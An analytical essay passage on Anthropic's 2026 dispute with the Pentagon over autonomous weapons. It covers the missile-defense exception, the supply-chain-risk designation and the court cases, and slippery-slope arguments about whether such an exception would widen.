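Michael's most specific public account of AI's role concerned Golden Dome. He told Pirate Wires that AI might separate decoys from missiles and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory, and that Anthropic was open to this. He did not say whether Claude or a more specialized program would do it. Albergotti reports that Amodei told Defense Secretary Hegseth in February 2026 that Claude could be used to automate missile defense. Neither side has publicly described a design in which Claude would give the order to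 fire.

Specialized programs seem better suited to both tasks Michael named. Telling a decoy from a warhead depends on infrared and radar measurements, and fast algorithms for matching weapons to targets already exist. A language model would be more useful for summarizing alerts for a commander or drafting firing rules before an attack. A person would still make the decision, but errors in the summary or the rules could lead to a wrong shot. A summary that described an airliner as a probable cruise missile could mislead a commander much as faulty data misled the crew of the Gettysburg.

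Anthropic's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was reliability. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amodei wrote that the leading AI systems were "not reliable enough" to power them. This raises a question about the exception for missile defense, because a model too unreliable to choose targets on a battlefield does not become more reliable when the target is a missile. Anthropic could reply that a wrong shot at an object in space usually does less harm, and that failing to stop a nuclear missile does far more. This argument about stakes is reasonable, but it holds only if the object really is a missile.

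A limit based on reliability may also be temporary. Models have improved a great deal since February. If a later version passed the right tests, Anthropic would have less reason to oppose its use in other weapons, and the exception could then widen with the company's consent.

### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a law. If the Pentagon loosened it, a company that had accepted the clause would have no contractual ground to object to the new uses, as long as they were lawful.

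Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

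The Pentagon formalized the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat. The email also suggests that both men still thought they could agree on wording.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the law at issue in her court was baseless. She also noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

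In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). This reasoning resembles Michael's complaint about exceptions, but the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and neither ruling depended on whether a missile-defense exception could work.

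On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

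Michael said in March that three other companies, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department brought OpenAI and xAI into its classified work and was trying to add Google. Also in March, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) asked companies that had reportedly accepted "any lawful use" whether anyone had trained or tested their models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. This question matters more for safety than the wording of the clause, because a contract can permit a use that nobody has tested.

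### Why might an exception widen?

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh asks how accepting one policy can make a second one more likely, even if many supporters of the first oppose the second. This can happen even when people understand the difference between the two policies. Several of the mechanisms he describes could apply to automatic missile defense.

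Building a system to fire automatically at missiles can make it cheaper to extend automatic fire to other targets. Suppose a military spends $1 billion on sensors, software and tests for missile defense, and adding crewed aircraft would cost another $20 million. If the military values that addition at $100 million, it would not build the whole system to get it, but it would pay the extra $20 million once the system existed. Sometimes the addition costs almost nothing because the weapon already has the necessary mode, as Patriot did in 1991.

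Precedent can also change what people think is acceptable. Volokh argues that people often treat a law permitting something as evidence that it is right. This fits Bode and Watts's account of air defense, in which a minimal human role gradually came to seem normal. Officials can appeal to consistency too, and ask why a laser that is allowed to shoot down a drone is not allowed to shoot at the truck that launched it.

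Israel reduced Iranian missile fire in 2026 partly by bombing launchers, and a government could make that argument more easily by describing such strikes as missile defense. But launchers have crews, so letting a machine choose which launchers to strike would abandon the limit against targeting people, even if the strikes were still called missile defense.

Each time a military extends the area of automatic fire, opponents may decide that the change is too small to fight over. But after ten extensions of 20 percent each, the area is about six times the original.

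Pressure from rivals can speed this up. Michael wants greater autonomy for drones and underwater vehicles partly because China could build the same. Companies face a similar problem with each other. If four companies each have an 80 percent chance of refusing to drop a restriction, and they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A buyer that needs only one supplier succeeds the other 59 percent of the time. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter warning that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies in this way. Because the Pentagon wanted several suppliers, a united group had more bargaining power than this example suggests, but most of the companies did not hold out.

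Volokh also describes a mechanism close to Michael's argument, in which some people may prefer either extreme to a compromise they consider unworkable. A legislature of 100 members might, for example, be choosing among a full ban on autonomous weapons, a ban with an exception for missile defense, and permission for all lawful uses.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
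| 40 | Exception | Full ban | All lawful uses |
| 30 | Full ban | All lawful uses | Exception |
| 30 | All lawful uses | Exception | Full ban |

If the legislature starts with a full ban, it votes 70 to 30 to add the exception for missile defense. It later votes 60 to 40 to replace the exception with permission for all lawful uses, even though 70 members prefer the original ban to that result. The second vote passes because of the 30 members who dislike exceptions most. Once the ban is gone, they prefer a simple permissive rule to a complicated one. The 40 who wanted only missile defense might have done better to keep the ban.

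### Why might it hold?

An exception can specify the target and the place instead of relying on the word "defensive." In a January email, Michael told Amodei that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, and for many weapons he is right. In 1973, for example, Egypt used antiaircraft missiles to protect its army as it attacked across the Suez Canal. A rule based on target and place might allow automatic fire only at objects more than 30 km up that are falling faster than 3 km/s, or only at drones over a closed military range. Using such a system against trucks would require a different rule, and reviewers could see the change.

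This kind of limit suits fire-control software better than a language model. An interceptor's software takes in certain measurements and controls certain weapons, so engineers can build many of the limits into it. A language model that helps rank incoming missiles could also help rank people on a target list. The exception would then depend on what users ask the model to do, and Anthropic could not see their requests. Michael's complaint about exceptions is therefore more persuasive as an argument about general-purpose AI than about missile defense.

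Commanders also have reason to resist wider automatic fire, because a mistaken shot can kill their own pilots. In 2003, the Air Force withdrew Patriot batteries' freedom to fire after the loss of the F/A-18, and outside critics did not have to force the change. Fear of friendly fire is a weaker safeguard where a military has few of its own people or aircraft nearby. A commander might accept a much higher error rate over enemy territory, where mostly foreign civilians would be at risk.

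Clear lines can help people stop at the same place. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who cannot fully coordinate often settle on an option that stands out, because each expects the others to choose it too. "No automatic fire at people" stands out, but a limit of 40 km does not, since 45 km would serve nearly as well. Nuclear weapons are a current example. France, Britain, China and the United States have all said they would keep humans involved in decisions to use them, and the Pentagon told The Washington Post in February that it still required a human in the loop, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But even a clear line can move under pressure, as when Eisenhower gave officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defense and soon extended it to retaliation.

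The dispute with Anthropic gave the AI companies a chance to insist on the same limits. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that his company and most of the field shared Anthropic's limits. OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's clause for unclassified work, and it then reached an agreement for classified work. Ma describes the new deal as similar to the one Anthropic had, so OpenAI may have kept some of the limits, but only Anthropic lost its place over them. Even a limit that everyone can recognize is hard to maintain if companies that insist on it lose their contracts to companies that don't. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and risking a designation.

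Volokh's argument also suggests that an exception can be made safer by making the next step harder to take. In the imaginary legislature, a rule requiring two-thirds support to move beyond missile defense would have stopped the second vote, because 60 members would not have been enough. The 40 who favored the exception could then have supported it without fearing the final result. A law against automatic fire at people could likewise make some critics more willing to accept automatic fire at missiles. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses gave them no such assurance.

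### What would count against each view?

Automatic fire may spread to other weapons even if the exception for missile defense doesn't cause it. Larger attacks could lead a government to adopt automatic missile defense and later to automate other weapons, so the order of events is weak evidence, as it was for Eisenhower's two grants of authority. Comparing countries would be more useful. If those that had never accepted automatic missile defense automated their other weapons just as quickly, the exception would probably not be the cause.

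The prediction that the exception will widen would also look wrong if a military had the technology and a strong reason to use it more broadly, but kept to the original targets for years. SIPRI's finding that the full automatic mode of Aegis is only for self-defense against anti-ship missiles is some evidence of such restraint. Restraint shows little when there is no fighting, because the military gives up nothing by it. The evidence would be much stronger if the Navy had kept that limit through the recent fighting in the Red Sea and around Iran, but it has not disclosed whether it did.

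The strongest evidence against the view that an exception can hold would be a documented decision to let a missile-defense system fire automatically at crewed aircraft, launchers or troops, if officials justified it by the system's existing role and skipped a new review. Adding one kind of target would not be enough evidence by itself, because a military might tighten another limit at the same time, as the Navy did with Phalanx. If a military left its automatic modes unchanged after killing its own pilots, that would weaken the argument that commanders keep automation narrow because they fear friendly fire.

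Experience with contracts could provide evidence for or against Michael's narrower claim that exceptions don't work. The claim would look weak if the Pentagon signed an agreement with a named missile-defense exception and used it for several years without constant renegotiation. If a supplier instead delayed an urgent defense while lawyers argued over whether the exception covered a new kind of drone, that would support his claim.
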